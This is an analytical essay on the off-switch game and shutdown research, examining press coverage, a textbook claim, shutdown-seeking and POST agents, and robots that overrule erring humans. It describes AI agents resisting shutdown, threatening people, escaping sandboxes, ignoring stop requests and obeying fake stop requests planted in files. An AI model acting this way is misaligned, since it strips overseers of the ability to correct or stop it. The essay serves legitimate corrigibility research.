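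In the calculations in "The Off-Switch Game", the robot's incentive to defer to the human rises as it becomes less certain what the human wants. It produces the most value for the customer when it is as uncertain as the evidence warrants. Any further doubt makes it defer more and achieve less.

The hotel example shows one way this can happen. Suppose the evidence supports a belief that the booking is worth between −10 and +90 to Harriet, and she errs 5 per cent of the time. On average, she gets 40 if Robbie simply books and 38.45 if it asks her first, so booking is better for her. Now suppose the designer has widened Robbie's belief to run from −60 to +140. The average is still 40, but Robbie now estimates that asking is worth 46.1, so it asks. Harriet loses 1.55 on average because Robbie is more uncertain than the evidence warrants.

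If she never erred, asking would be the best choice under both beliefs, and the extra doubt would do no harm beyond taking up her time to answer. So in a game with one possible action, too much doubt does damage only because the human makes mistakes. *Should robots be obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, makes the related point that if the human is imperfect, a robot that acts on its own estimate of what she wants can do better than one that follows every order. Building in blind obedience therefore gives up the chance that the robot will outperform her.

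Even when the human never makes mistakes, a robot with several actions to choose from can be less useful if it doubts too much, because she can only accept or reject the action it proposes. Suppose there are two hotels, one worth 30 to Harriet and the other worth −20, and she has given Robbie a hint that is right 80 per cent of the time. If Robbie proposes the hotel the hint favours, she gets 0.8 × 30 = 24 on average, since she rejects the bad hotel and gets 0. If Robbie doubts the hint so much that it proposes a hotel at random, she gets 15 on average. With ten hotels, only one of them good, following an equally reliable hint is still worth 24, but picking at random is worth only 3.

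Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern in their modified game. The more actions the robot had to choose from, the more value the designer had to give up to secure a given incentive to defer. They advise designers to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. They also infer that giving AI systems an incentive to accept oversight will probably become harder as the systems' decisions become more complex. The evidence for this is a set of plots from a simplified game with normally distributed preferences, so it is suggestive at best.

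## Press reports of 2017: a theorem told as an experiment on robots

In June 2017, about half a year after "The Off-Switch Game" appeared on arXiv, a handful of news sites covered it. Most of them reported what the paper had proved as something robots had done. In the Inverse article *Like Humans, Insecure Robots Are Easier to Control*, Templeton writes of the overconfident robots, "They deactivated their own off-switches."

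At least some of the coverage drew on New Scientist, which had interviewed Hadfield-Menell. Gizmodo credits the magazine for his comments on Facebook's news feed, and ZME Science quotes him on the same subject without saying where he spoke. TechRadar published Geere's *Self-doubting robots could integrate more easily into society*, and BGR published *Messing with robots' self-confidence could prevent the AI apocalypse* on 7 June 2017.

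### What the paper contains

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved two theorems and a corollary and plotted curves, without building or training a robot. To draw a curve, they chose a belief for the robot and a level of error for the human, then used both to calculate Δ from its formula. The curves contain no measurements, so anyone who repeats the calculation should get the same ones.

Templeton's statement that highly confident robots "learned to deactivate the switch" therefore describes something that never happened. The robot in the model makes a single choice and doesn't learn. Templeton also mentions "experimenters" whom the robot can ignore, but the human in the game is a player with her own preferences and isn't running a test.

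ZME Science likewise says the team "set up an experiment". Gizmodo correctly calls the game a mathematical model. But it also says the game's purpose was to "put some data behind this idea" and that the team planned to continue with "larger datasets", although the paper has no dataset.

TechRadar and BGR use the word "simulation", which is closer, since working out what an imaginary robot would gain is a simulation in a loose sense. *Should robots be obedient?*, published in May 2017 by three of the paper's four authors, reports actual simulations. In them, a simulated human gives a series of orders and a simulated robot tries to work out her preferences from them. The standard set-up gives the robot ten possible actions, each described by ten features, and draws both the features and her preferences at random. If the robot's model left out features that she cared about, the robot disobeyed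 too often and could do worse than one that followed every order. If the model included irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than it needed to be.

That paper says the off-switch game had treated the robot's uncertainty only "in the abstract". In a footnote, it defines "robot" as any autonomous system.

### The robot that turns itself back on

According to Geere, robots with a lot of self-confidence "turned themselves right back on". In BGR's longer version of the same story, a robot restarts itself after learning that a human has shut it off.

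This can't happen in the game, where the robot can overrule the human only by bypassing the switch before she can press it.

The slip barely affects the result. Suppose Robbie could restart itself and initially estimates that Harriet would like the hotel. It would lose nothing by waiting for her decision, since it could overrule her afterwards. After she switched it off, it would stay off if the hotels she rejects are worth less than zero to her on average, and restart and book the room if they are worth more than zero. The same average decides whether Robbie defers in the original game, so Harriet gets the final say in the same cases.

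Both reports make a more serious mistake about why the doubtful robot stays off. Geere says that it did so "even if it judged that it was doing a good job", and BGR says much the same. In the model, the robot stays off because the human's pressing the switch changes its estimate of the action, as Harriet's objection to the hotel changes Robbie's. A robot that still judged its action to be good after that would restart if it could. Without the change in its estimate, the robot seems merely timid, and BGR concludes that "a bit of anxiety" makes robots more likely to comply.

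### Confidence in what?

ZME Science reports that a highly confident machine "would never allow the human player to switch it off", while one with low confidence "would always allow the player to shut it down". Each claim is true only under some assumption about how often the human errs. If Harriet never errs, even a nearly certain Robbie gains a little by asking her, and a completely certain Robbie loses nothing by asking. If she errs 40 per cent of the time, Robbie may book without asking even when it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the booking is a mistake.

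The reports also get wrong what the robot is uncertain about. In the paper, it is uncertain about the action's utility to the human. The reports instead describe self-doubt, insecurity and anxiety, and ZME Science refers to the robot's sense of "its own usefulness", which looks like a misreading of "utility". Robbie could be superb at booking hotels, and know it, and still not know whether Harriet wants a particular hotel. Doubts about its own skill matter only if they make the action's value to her uncertain, and her ability to switch it off helps with those doubts only if she can foresee the mistake.

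Some reports do discuss the human's judgement elsewhere. Gizmodo mentions the AI's "lack of confidence in human decision making" as a separate factor. Templeton explains that robots need a minimum of confidence and some scepticism about human input, and gives the example of a car that won't let a child out before it reaches school. ZME Science contrasts the child with an adult passenger, whom the car should obey, and says the best robots will balance confidence and doubt. This is a fair account of the paper's analysis of human error, and much better than the "never" and "always" in the paragraph before it.

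"Balance" could suggest that a moderate amount of doubt is best, but the paper recommends as much doubt as the evidence warrants, which may be a lot or very little. Gizmodo says the study reaches no conclusion about how much confidence is too much. The study gives no figure, but it does give the rule that doubt should match the evidence. Geere quotes the paper's conclusion accurately, including the plans to study repeated decisions and robots with faulty models.

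### Why it matters that nobody ran an experiment

The theorem describes what follows if a machine maximises a human's expected utility and assigns the right probabilities, so it applies to a particular machine only as far as the machine meets those assumptions. The reports described an experiment in which somebody built confident robots and the robots disabled their switches. Such an experiment would have given readers evidence about real machines that a theorem can't provide.

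In *Experiments versus models*, Mary Morgan (2005), who studies the history and methods of economics, distinguishes experiments from models by what they are made of. An economic experiment brings a piece of the real world into the laboratory, in this case real people making decisions, while a model is an artificial world made of mathematics. A model's results can surprise its builder, who can always trace them back to what she put in. An experiment can also "confound" researchers by producing behaviour that existing theory can't explain.

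One of Morgan's examples is the Prisoner's Dilemma, to which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their own game. In the usual one-shot version, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so the model predicts that two self-interested players will both betray. In the laboratory, people kept cooperating. Morgan describes how experimenters first treat such results as a flaw in the design and try to get rid of them, then eventually accept them as real behaviour that needs explaining. Nobody had found a mistake in the proof, but it didn't describe how the people in the experiments behaved.

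Experiments on shutdown now exist. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of AI agents working on software tasks, inserted a request to stop, and looked at what seven language models did next. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on where the tasks came from. The highest rate for any model on any set of tasks was 11.7 per cent. On two of the three sets the models' commands were never carried out, so these were tests of how a model responds to a request, not of whether it can defeat a working switch.

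Some of the results couldn't occur in the off-switch game. When the model Kimi K3 received an order to stop because it had nearly used up its text budget, it took this as a reason to hurry and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In the game, the human either presses the switch or doesn't, and the robot can't misunderstand her.

In another test, Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop requests in files that the models had to read, and gave the models no way to check who had sent the requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had ignored only 4 per cent of the genuine requests on tasks from the same set, stopped for 26 of the 32 fake ones. This result matters to engineers who are considering an off switch that works by text message. The off-switch game doesn't cover fake requests, because only Harriet can reach the switch.

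Technical writers usually distinguish theoretical work from experiments. For example, *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites the game for its analysis of a rational agent's incentives and uses tests on language models as evidence of how the models behave.

### Would a doubtful Facebook have had less fake news?

Hadfield-Menell himself applied the result to Facebook. According to Gizmodo's account of the New Scientist interview, he gave the news feed as an example of an overconfident machine, because it showed people what it expected them to click on without checking whether it should. ZME Science quotes him as saying that if Facebook had considered this, "we might not have had such a problem with fake news". The paper does not make this argument, and it mentions Facebook only in its references, in the title of the interview with LeCun.

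The theorem would support this remark only if the feed algorithm's objective were to do what is good for its readers. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes how feed algorithms mainly maximise predicted engagement, such as clicks, shares and likes. An algorithm with that objective can be very uncertain whether a reader will click on a story, but this only gives it a reason to learn more about what she clicks on. If a fact-checker removes a popular false story, the algorithm loses clicks. It can't be uncertain about whether clicks are good for people while clicks are its objective, so Facebook would have needed to change the objective before adding uncertainty could help.

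It would also have needed to decide whose good the feed should serve. The game has one human, but Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) argue in *What are you optimizing for?*, which Hadfield-Menell co-wrote, that a recommendation system has no single definition of value to follow. Readers, publishers and the company running the system all want different things, and the system's choices affect people who never use it. Suppose a reader loves a false story and shares it with everyone she knows. If the feed serves only her, she lets the story through, and this counts as a success under the theorem.

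Then somebody has to judge the posts well enough. Clicks are a poor guide, since early recommendation systems that relied on them ended up rewarding catchy headlines. People also say they watch more television than they approve of in retrospect. Facebook began using professional fact-checkers, who are presumably better judges of truth, but Stray and colleagues point out that verifying a single video may require finding and talking to a witness.

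That sort of checking is expensive, and the game assumes that asking is free. Suppose a good post is worth 1 to a reader, a fake one is worth −20, and, by the feed's estimate, a particular post has a 1 per cent chance of being fake. Showing it is worth 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79. Asking a faultless checker first is worth 0.99, so the check adds 0.20. If the chance is 50 per cent, showing the post is worth −9.5, but the feed can drop it and get 0. Asking is worth 0.5, so the check adds 0.5 over dropping the post.

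By Theorem 1, the incentive to defer cannot exceed the benefit of the actions the human allows. In this example, no check is worth more than 1, the value of one good post, however harmful the fakes are. If the feed has another decent post to show instead, the check is worth even less. So a feed with the right goal and an accurate estimate of its own uncertainty would replace most suspicious posts without asking anyone.

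That could still have meant less fake news, so Hadfield-Menell's "might" is defensible. But most of the improvement would have come from giving the feed a better goal, which the off-switch game takes for granted. The 2021 paper is largely about how to find one. One of its suggestions is to show people a summary of their past month's recommendations and ask how happy they are with it. This would be slower than counting clicks but probably closer to what they care about.

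Templeton extended the Facebook example by imagining a human who tells a news bot never to publish accurate articles with a certain political slant. He thought we might want the bot to overrule her, as the paper would allow if her judgement were bad enough. He wanted the bot to rely instead on its own observations of people's reading habits, but these are more or less the same clicks that caused the original problem.

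## A textbook's "if and only if"

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig cover the off-switch game in the fourth edition of their university textbook, *Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Unlike the reporters of 2017, they present the result as mathematics. But in their first chapter they reduce it to one sentence, where they write that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective".

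The "if" half means that uncertainty is enough to give a machine this incentive. Theorem 1 supports this under conditions the sentence leaves out: the robot must serve the human's interests and be unsure whether its action is good or bad for her, and she must choose well enough. The "only if" half is much bolder because it means that no machine anyone could design would have the incentive without uncertainty.

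### What the derivation proves

Section 16.7.2 of the textbook gives the proof, again using Robbie, Harriet and the expensive hotel. It is the argument for Theorem 1 written with integrals. The value of booking splits into a part from bad outcomes and a part from good ones, and asking Harriet removes the bad part. Booking and asking are worth the same only if Robbie assigns no probability to bad outcomes, which means Robbie is already certain that Harriet will like the hotel.

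This is correct, but chapter 16 refers to certainty that Harriet likes the action, while chapter 1 refers to certainty about the human objective. Robbie can be certain that Harriet likes the action without being certain of her objective. If it believes the hotel is worth between +5 and +105 to her, it is uncertain about her objective but gains nothing by asking, because every value in that range is positive.

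A robot can also have a reason to leave the human an off switch when it is certain of her preferences. Suppose Robbie knows Harriet's tastes perfectly, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the hotel has flooded, and Harriet would have heard. A dry room is worth 20 to her and a flooded one −30. Booking is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 30 = 15, while asking is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, because she would turn down a flooded room. Robbie therefore gains 3 by leaving her the switch. So the "only if" half fails even for the robot in the game, unless "the human objective" includes facts such as whether the hotel has flooded.

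Readers who discussed the sentence online had a blunter objection. One of them pointed out that anybody can write down a utility function that rewards a machine for shutting down, or punishes it heavily for staying on. Such a machine has an incentive to let people switch it off, however certain it is, and no proof about a hotel booking could show otherwise. Another reader mentioned attainable utility preservation, a penalty for side effects that can favour accepting shutdown without any model of the human. (Hadfield-Menell co-wrote a paper on it.)

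Others defended the textbook, replying that the statement probably does hold inside the model. One proposed saying more narrowly that chapter 16 analyses one incentive of one kind of agent, a player in an assistance game, and that this incentive is positive if and only if the agent is uncertain about the human objective.

That is a large improvement, and the context gives it some support. Russell and Norvig introduce the sentence as one of several "early results within the new framework", in which machines pursue human objectives without knowing exactly what those are. A careful student could take "a machine" to mean a machine of that kind. On a few pages of the same chapter, Russell and Norvig also leave out the "only if" and say that a machine that knows it doesn't know the complete objective has an incentive to ask permission and defer to human control.

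The narrower wording still needs the correction about the flood. It also needs the assumption, which one of the readers spotted, that people don't value pressing the button for its own sake. Suppose Harriet values making the final decision at 2. A Robbie that is certain the hotel is worth 10 then gets 12 by asking, instead of 10. The off-switch game rules this out by making her utility depend only on whether the action goes ahead.

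### Shutdown as the goal

Some researchers have seriously proposed rewarding a machine for being off, although a machine that switches itself off at once is useless. In 2016, Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter described an agent that, as *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) summarises it, heads for an inescapable "death" state as soon as it can. One way to get this behaviour is to make all the agent's rewards negative. If it receives −1 for every step it runs and 0 for being off, ten more steps are worth −10 and shutting down is worth 0. The agent doesn't need to be uncertain about what people want, or even know that people exist, to shut itself down.

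In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) suggest getting work out of such an agent by putting obstacles between it and the switch. For example, its makers could lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer access in exchange for completed tasks. As long as the agent can't crack the code, its best way to get shut down is to do the work. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts down, which shows its makers that it had learned to do so.

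Goldstein and Robinson think that this goal is much easier to define and reward than human flourishing. They also expect it to cause less trouble when an agent is never quite sure it has succeeded. An agent told to make a thousand paperclips might go on counting them, or making spares, as long as it assigns some probability to having failed, whereas an agent that has shut down can't do anything more.

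*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a variant in which the agent pursues a secondary goal, being helpful, if it can't shut itself down. The agent sits in a deliberately weak sandbox inside a strong one, with the off button between the two. The designers try to ensure that an agent with any worrying ability can quickly use it to escape the inner sandbox. For example, they might set up a website that shuts the agent down the first time it visits, so that an agent that gains unrestricted web access can switch itself off immediately. If they are worried about manipulation, they might provide puzzles about what other people are thinking and make them easier than manipulating a real person.

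In the off-switch game, everything hangs on Harriet's decision. Conitzer observes that people may be poor judges of whether to shut down an advanced AI, and may leave it running because they are enjoying the benefits. His safety valve needs no human decision at the critical moment. It does need very good decisions beforehand, and he sets out an informal proof that shows how good. Describe an AI by a list of scores for its abilities. Then nobody will ever create a dangerous AI if, for every dangerous list of scores,

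- some lower list is already enough to escape the inner sandbox,
- developers test an AI between those two levels before building anything stronger,
- that AI escapes and presses the button at once, and
- the developers then stop building stronger ones.

The proof is trivial once one grants all these assumptions, and Conitzer offers it mainly to expose them. The last assumption looks especially doubtful to copycat competitors and their investors, because a company whose product keeps switching itself off can make the inner sandbox harder to leave. Conitzer also imagines people coming to depend on an AI that works well for years and then discovers the way out.

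The main weakness of these agents, which Soares and colleagues worked out in 2015, is that they gain from being off and so have a reason to threaten people into switching them off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the owners could answer misbehaviour with a "slow shutdown", cutting the agent's computing power until it is almost off but can't do anything to hasten the end. The agent would then have little to gain from threats, provided that it expects its owners to stay calm, but frightened people tend to switch a machine off at once.

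Training could go wrong as well. An agent rewarded for pressing a shutdown button may come to value pressing it, and disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing without shutting down. Goldstein and Robinson also concede that the agent may resist attempts to replace its shutdown goal, so it isn't corrigible in the wider sense.

These are good reasons not to build a shutdown-seeking agent, or at least not yet, but they don't make the "only if" half of the textbook's claim true. Although such an agent doesn't solve the shutdown problem, because a solution must not cause the shutdown instruction, it plainly has a positive incentive to let people switch it off.

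### No preference about when the run ends

A machine that neither seeks nor resists shutdown would be more useful. Utility indifference was an attempt to build one by adjusting the agent's score. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes changing the structure of the agent's preferences instead. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is one possible run of the agent, from start to shutdown. If two runs last equally long, the agent might prefer the one with more paperclips. It has no preference between runs of different lengths, by which Thornley means that it picks at random.

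No ordinary utility function can produce this pattern. If a short run and a long run had equal utility, adding one paperclip to either would make the agent prefer it, but Thornley's agent still has no preference between them however many paperclips are added. Thornley compares it to somebody who is torn between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still torn when the mint has chocolate chips, but who always takes mint with chips over plain mint.

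Thornley argues that such an agent would not decide at random whether to resist shutdown. In his account, a competent agent in the real world is never certain how long it will run. Whatever it does, each length keeps some probability, so it is choosing between gambles on the same set of lengths. He then assumes that competent agents won't give anything up to change the odds between things they have no preference among. If an ice cream shop picks the flavour by spinning a wheel, a customer with no favourite won't bribe the staff to bias the spin. So the agent won't give anything up to change the odds between shorter and longer runs.

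In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can resist shutdown at a cost of one paperclip:

| Choice | Paperclips if it runs one step | Paperclips if it runs two steps | Chance of two steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its average number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent ignores the last two columns and allows shutdown, because doing so gives it one more paperclip for each possible length of the run. It would do so even if it knew all the odds and had a goal that no human shares, whereas the robot in the off-switch game needs the right goal and some doubt.

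The argument fails in some cases. If the agent resists and is still running at the second step, it may infer that it is powerful enough to make ten paperclips instead of two. Resisting then looks better in the two-step column, so the comparison no longer favours allowing shutdown. Thornley expects such cases to be rare, and expects the resistance in them to use few resources and be easy to notice.

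It is debatable whether this agent has a "positive incentive" in the textbook's sense. It gains nothing from the shutdown itself and allows it only because resisting would use up a paperclip. By the same rule, it wouldn't give up a paperclip to mend a broken switch. Robbie, with the belief from −40 to +60, would give up anything less than 8 to keep Harriet's switch working, because it learns something from her decision. So Thornley's agent is a weaker counterexample than one that seeks shutdown, though an engineer might be content with a machine that won't give up anything to disable its switch.

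### Training it, and what it costs

Unlike the off-switch game, this proposal comes with a training method. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, put agents in small grids to collect coins, with a button that delays shutdown. Each agent played the same grid 32 times, without remembering its earlier attempts. The reward for a coin of value c was

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

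Here i is the attempt number, a is how many times the agent has already chosen a run of this length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most coins it could have collected in a run of this length, and λ is a constant below 1. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths, an agent's reward on its second attempt is multiplied by 0.95 if it repeats the length of its first run and by 1.05 if it switches. Alternating would earn the most, but the agent can't remember its last choice, so it does best to choose at random. Dividing by m keeps a longer run from earning extra reward just because it offers more coins.

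On new grids, agents trained this way collected about 74 per cent of the coin value available for the length they had chosen, compared with 67 and 64 per cent for agents trained in the ordinary way with two standard algorithms. Cullen and colleagues had not expected an improvement, and suspect that choosing lengths at random kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

A later post on the project, also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, covers two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. After training on multiple-choice questions about runs of known length, the models faced questions in which they could give something up to make a longer run more likely. Qwen's average probability of doing so fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. This is evidence that the training carries over to a new kind of question, but both models still fall well short of the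 "never" in Thornley's theorem. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so was better at every length.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such agents perform worse. He compares them to someone who decides not to pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be richer if he hasn't paid. The tax evader ignores that paying affects whether he goes to jail, and the agent likewise ignores that it could run for longer and collect more.

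In one of the choices that Cullen and colleagues gave a language model, the short run had a coin worth 2 and the long run had a coin worth 4. An agent that picks a length at random averages 3, and an ordinary agent gets 4. Both get the maximum usefulness score, because Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness against the best result for the chosen length. If the larger coin were worth 400, the averages would be 201 and 400, and the scores would still be equal. They acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

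Thornley answers part of this. He says the random choices belong to training, where the agent knows how long each run will be, and should disappear once every action leaves some chance of every length. He also denies that the agent reasons like the tax dodger, who would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. The agent has no preference between a longer run and a shorter one, so he argues that it makes no mistake by its own preferences.

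But its user may well have that preference, and the user bears the consequences. Thornley himself gives an example. An agent that cares only about its user's bank balance can earn $1 honestly, with a 99 per cent chance of running on and making another $100, or steal $2, with a 99 per cent chance of being shut down before it can make the other $100. Honest work earns $100 on average, and stealing earns $3. The agent steals anyway, because for any given length of run, stealing earns $1 more. Thornley proposes shutting the agent down, which it allows, and retraining it to count theft as bad.

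That deals with theft, but not with an agent that lets its own subscription lapse because renewing would cost its user $1 today, even if it could have earned her $100 tomorrow. Thorstad's objection therefore stands, in the sense that indifference to run length can make an agent less useful. How much less useful is unknown outside coin games and multiple-choice questions, and some users might gladly accept the loss for a machine that leaves such renewals to them.

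### What is left of the sentence

The off-switch game is one of eight kinds of proposal that Cullen and colleagues list for agents that allow shutdown. The "only if" half is false as a statement about machines in general, because shutdown-seeking agents are a counterexample, whatever their other faults.

The "if" half is true under the conditions of Theorem 1, and so is a much narrower version of the "only if" half. If a robot's only aim is the good of a human who never errs and doesn't care who makes the decision, then the robot gains by leaving her the off switch if and only if it is unsure whether its action would help or harm her.

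## Wikipedia's two accounts, one with the condition about human error and one without

Wikipedia describes the off-switch game in two articles, but only one states that the result depends on the human's judgement. This section compares their wording as of December 2026.

Wikipedia's article on instrumental convergence covers the hypothesis that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. It quotes Russell on the coffee robot and then describes a remedy, which is to have the machine pursue whatever the human thinks the goal is. According to the article, "as long as the machine is uncertain" about that goal, it will accept being turned off, "because it believes the human knows the goal best".

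The article on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, similarly explains that an uncertain agent treats being turned off as evidence about what the human wants. But it adds that the incentive exists "only if the human is sufficiently rational". It also mentions a trade-off, since a very uncertain agent won't be useful but one with little uncertainty may not let people turn it off.

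Both articles cite "The Off-Switch Game", and the alignment article is closer to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write in their introduction that the robot has a positive incentive to leave its switch working "provided H [the human] is not too irrational". Their abstract omits this condition for an uncertain robot. It mentions the human's rationality only when discussing agents with fixed objectives, then presents uncertainty as the key insight. Someone summarising the paper from its abstract could easily write the sentence in the instrumental convergence article.

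The clause about the human knowing the goal best doesn't supply the missing condition, because even the erring human in the game knows exactly what the action is worth to her and still sometimes presses the switch when she shouldn't. The article's description of the goal may obscure this. In the game, the robot's goal is what is actually good for Harriet, so her decision can be wrong. It could hardly be wrong if the goal were whatever she thinks at the moment, as the article describes it.

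The alignment article errs slightly in the other direction. A robot is less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but one with good reason to be very unsure can be most useful by asking. Still, the article's readers at least learn that the human has to be good enough at choosing. Two groups of researchers examined how good in 2017.

### An erring human as a rational one with other tastes

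Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had answered this question in Theorem 2 for a robot whose belief is a bell curve. Their examples also assumed that the human's errors follow a "soft-max" pattern, becoming rarer as the stakes rise. Wängberg and colleagues considered both assumptions unrealistic in most cases. Many beliefs don't fit a bell curve. For example, Robbie might think that a software update has a 95 per cent chance of being slightly useful to Harriet and a 5 per cent chance of deleting all her photographs.

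"A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game" also criticizes the original analysis on more theoretical grounds. Game theory assumes that every player is rational, but the original analysis treats the human as irrational, so it is not fully game-theoretic. The paper instead models the human as a rational player with a random utility function.

Suppose Harriet makes the right choice nine times out of ten. Because she has only two options, the wrong choice is always the worst one available. She therefore behaves exactly like someone who never makes a mistake but whose preferences flip one time in ten, so that she wants whatever is worst for the real Harriet. (With three options this would no longer work, since a person who errs might pick the second best.)

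In the rewritten game, Nature first picks whether the action is good or bad and then whether Harriet's preferences are normal or flipped, which gives four cases. The robot sees neither move. Harriet and the robot want the same thing unless her preferences are flipped, in which case any gain for the robot is a loss for her, as in chess.

Wängberg and colleagues therefore treat the game as non-cooperative, whereas the original is cooperative. In their view, Harriet and the robot can be in real conflict because they may disagree about what serves her interests. But the flipped Harriet is only a modelling device. The robot still maximises the real Harriet's utility, and she doesn't want a bad outcome even when she picks one.

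### Five numbers

What the robot should do then depends on five statistics. Suppose Robbie could move Harriet to an earlier flight but isn't sure she would like that.

| Statistic | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Probability that the action is good for her | 70% |
| Average utility if it is good | +20 |
| Average utility if it is bad | −30 |
| Probability that she chooses correctly if it is good | 90% |
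| Probability that she chooses correctly if it is bad | 80% |

Changing the flight without asking is worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5. If Robbie defers, Harriet approves 90 per cent of the good changes and mistakenly approves 20 per cent of the bad ones, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 20 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 30 = 10.8. Switching itself off is worth 0, so Robbie defers, and Δ is 5.8.

The same figure comes from comparing the benefit Harriet blocks by rejecting good changes, 0.7 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.4, with the harm she stops by rejecting bad ones, 0.3 × 0.8 × 30 = 7.2. Deferring is better than acting if the harm she stops is larger than the benefit she blocks. Here she could reject about half of the good changes before Robbie would do better by not asking.

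Wängberg and colleagues compare acting with deferring in a corollary, but the printed version is wrong. It omits the total benefit of the good actions, and what remains can never be above zero. Read literally, the corollary implies that a robot never does better by acting than by deferring, however often the human errs. This is roughly the claim in Wikipedia's instrumental convergence article, but Wängberg and colleagues' main theorem contradicts it. That theorem also has a misprint. Its formula for deferring uses the probability that the human stops a bad action instead of the probability that she lets one through. The proof has the correct formula, which is the one used for Harriet's flight.

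A more important problem is that the five numbers aren't always enough. Wängberg and colleagues present their result as covering any pattern of human error, but their proof multiplies the share of good actions that she approves by the average value of all good actions. That is correct only if the good actions she approves are, on average, as good as the good actions she rejects. If she makes fewer mistakes about important actions, the good actions she approves will be better on average than the ones she rejects.

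The difference can change the robot's decision. If Harriet's errors about the hotel worth between −10 and +90 to her follow the soft-max pattern with β at 6.6, asking and booking are both worth 40. She approves about 95 per cent of the good hotels and stops about 67 per cent of the bad ones. By the five-number formula, these figures make asking worth only 38.3, so Robbie should book. The formula undervalues asking because it assumes that the good hotels she rejects are worth 45 on average, when they are mostly ones she would barely have liked and average about 8.

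The formula gives the right answer if it uses shares of value and harm instead of counts of hotels. She lets through 99 per cent of the good hotels' total value and 27 per cent of the bad ones' total harm. So for a robot deciding whether to leave its switch working, the amount of value lost or harm done through the human's mistakes matters more than the number of mistakes.

### When disobedience pays

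The off-switch game ends after one decision. In *Should robots be obedient?*, Milli and colleagues study a human who gives a series of orders, from which the robot can gradually learn what she likes.

At each step, the human orders the robot to take an action, and the robot then chooses which action to take. Every action has a list of features, and its value to her is a weighted sum of them. Only she knows the weights, but both want her to get as much value as possible. She sometimes orders an action that isn't the best one for her, but she makes a mistake less often the more value it would lose her.

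Milli and colleagues compare this robot with one that obeys every order. They prove that a robot that updates its beliefs correctly, then picks the action with the best expected result, does at least as well on average as the obedient robot. The two robots behave identically if and only if the human never makes a mistake.

Suppose Harriet orders tea or coffee every morning. She always prefers tea, which is worth 1 more to her than coffee. But she is half asleep, and on 30 per cent of mornings she orders coffee by mistake. An obedient Robbie therefore brings her the better drink on 70 per cent of mornings. Now suppose Robbie knows how often she errs but starts with no idea which drink she prefers. It will eventually infer that she prefers tea, because most of her orders are for tea. It then brings tea every day, which is worth 0.3 a day more to her than obedience.

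Robbie starts to overrule her long before it is sure what she prefers. If she orders tea on the first two mornings and coffee on the third, the probability that she prefers tea is 70 per cent, so Robbie brings tea. It disobeys her even though it is still uncertain what she wants and is trying to give her that. The same would happen if the two options were carrying on with a task and switching off, so a machine can meet the condition in the instrumental convergence article and still refuse to switch off.

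Robbie always hears Harriet's order before it decides, so unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it never has a reason to stop her from giving one.

The worse the human is at giving orders, the more a robot can eventually gain by disobeying her, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants. If Harriet errs on 30 per cent of mornings, a Robbie that brings whichever drink she has ordered more often will be right 92 per cent of the time after eleven orders, 22 percentage points more than if it obeyed her. If she errs on 40 per cent of mornings, it will be right 75 per cent of the time, a gain of 15 points. In the long run, though, the gain is 30 points at the lower error rate and 40 at the higher one. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations.

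The robot becomes less obedient as it learns. If its estimate of the human's preferences approaches the truth, it eventually follows only the orders that are right. This is good for the human if the robot's model of her is accurate, but Milli and colleagues think it almost certainly won't be, and warn that the advantage of autonomy can easily become "the rebellion regret".

### When the robot has the wrong model of her

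Now suppose Harriet never makes a mistake. She prefers tea after a good night's sleep and coffee after a bad one, by 1 in each case, and she sleeps badly on 30 per cent of nights. Robbie's designers didn't include sleep in its model. Robbie sees the same orders as before, about 70 per cent tea and 30 per cent coffee, and concludes that she prefers tea and sometimes orders coffee by mistake. It brings tea every day and is wrong on 30 per cent of mornings, although obeying her would have been right every time.

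Robbie can't distinguish this Harriet from the half-asleep one by her orders alone. Whether an order is a mistake depends on what she cares about, and a robot whose model leaves out something she cares about will mistake some of her good decisions for errors. More orders of the same kind make it more confident instead of correcting it. In the simulations, robots with such missing features did worse than obedient ones. Robots with irrelevant extra features still did better than obedient ones, so Milli and colleagues advise designers to make the model too complex rather than too simple.

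In some cases, leaving things out of the model makes the robot ignore an order from the start. In one example, three actions have feature scores of (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever weights the human has, one of the two outer actions is at least as good as the middle one, so a robot with this model never has a reason to prefer the middle action. If the human orders the middle action, the robot treats the order as a mistake.

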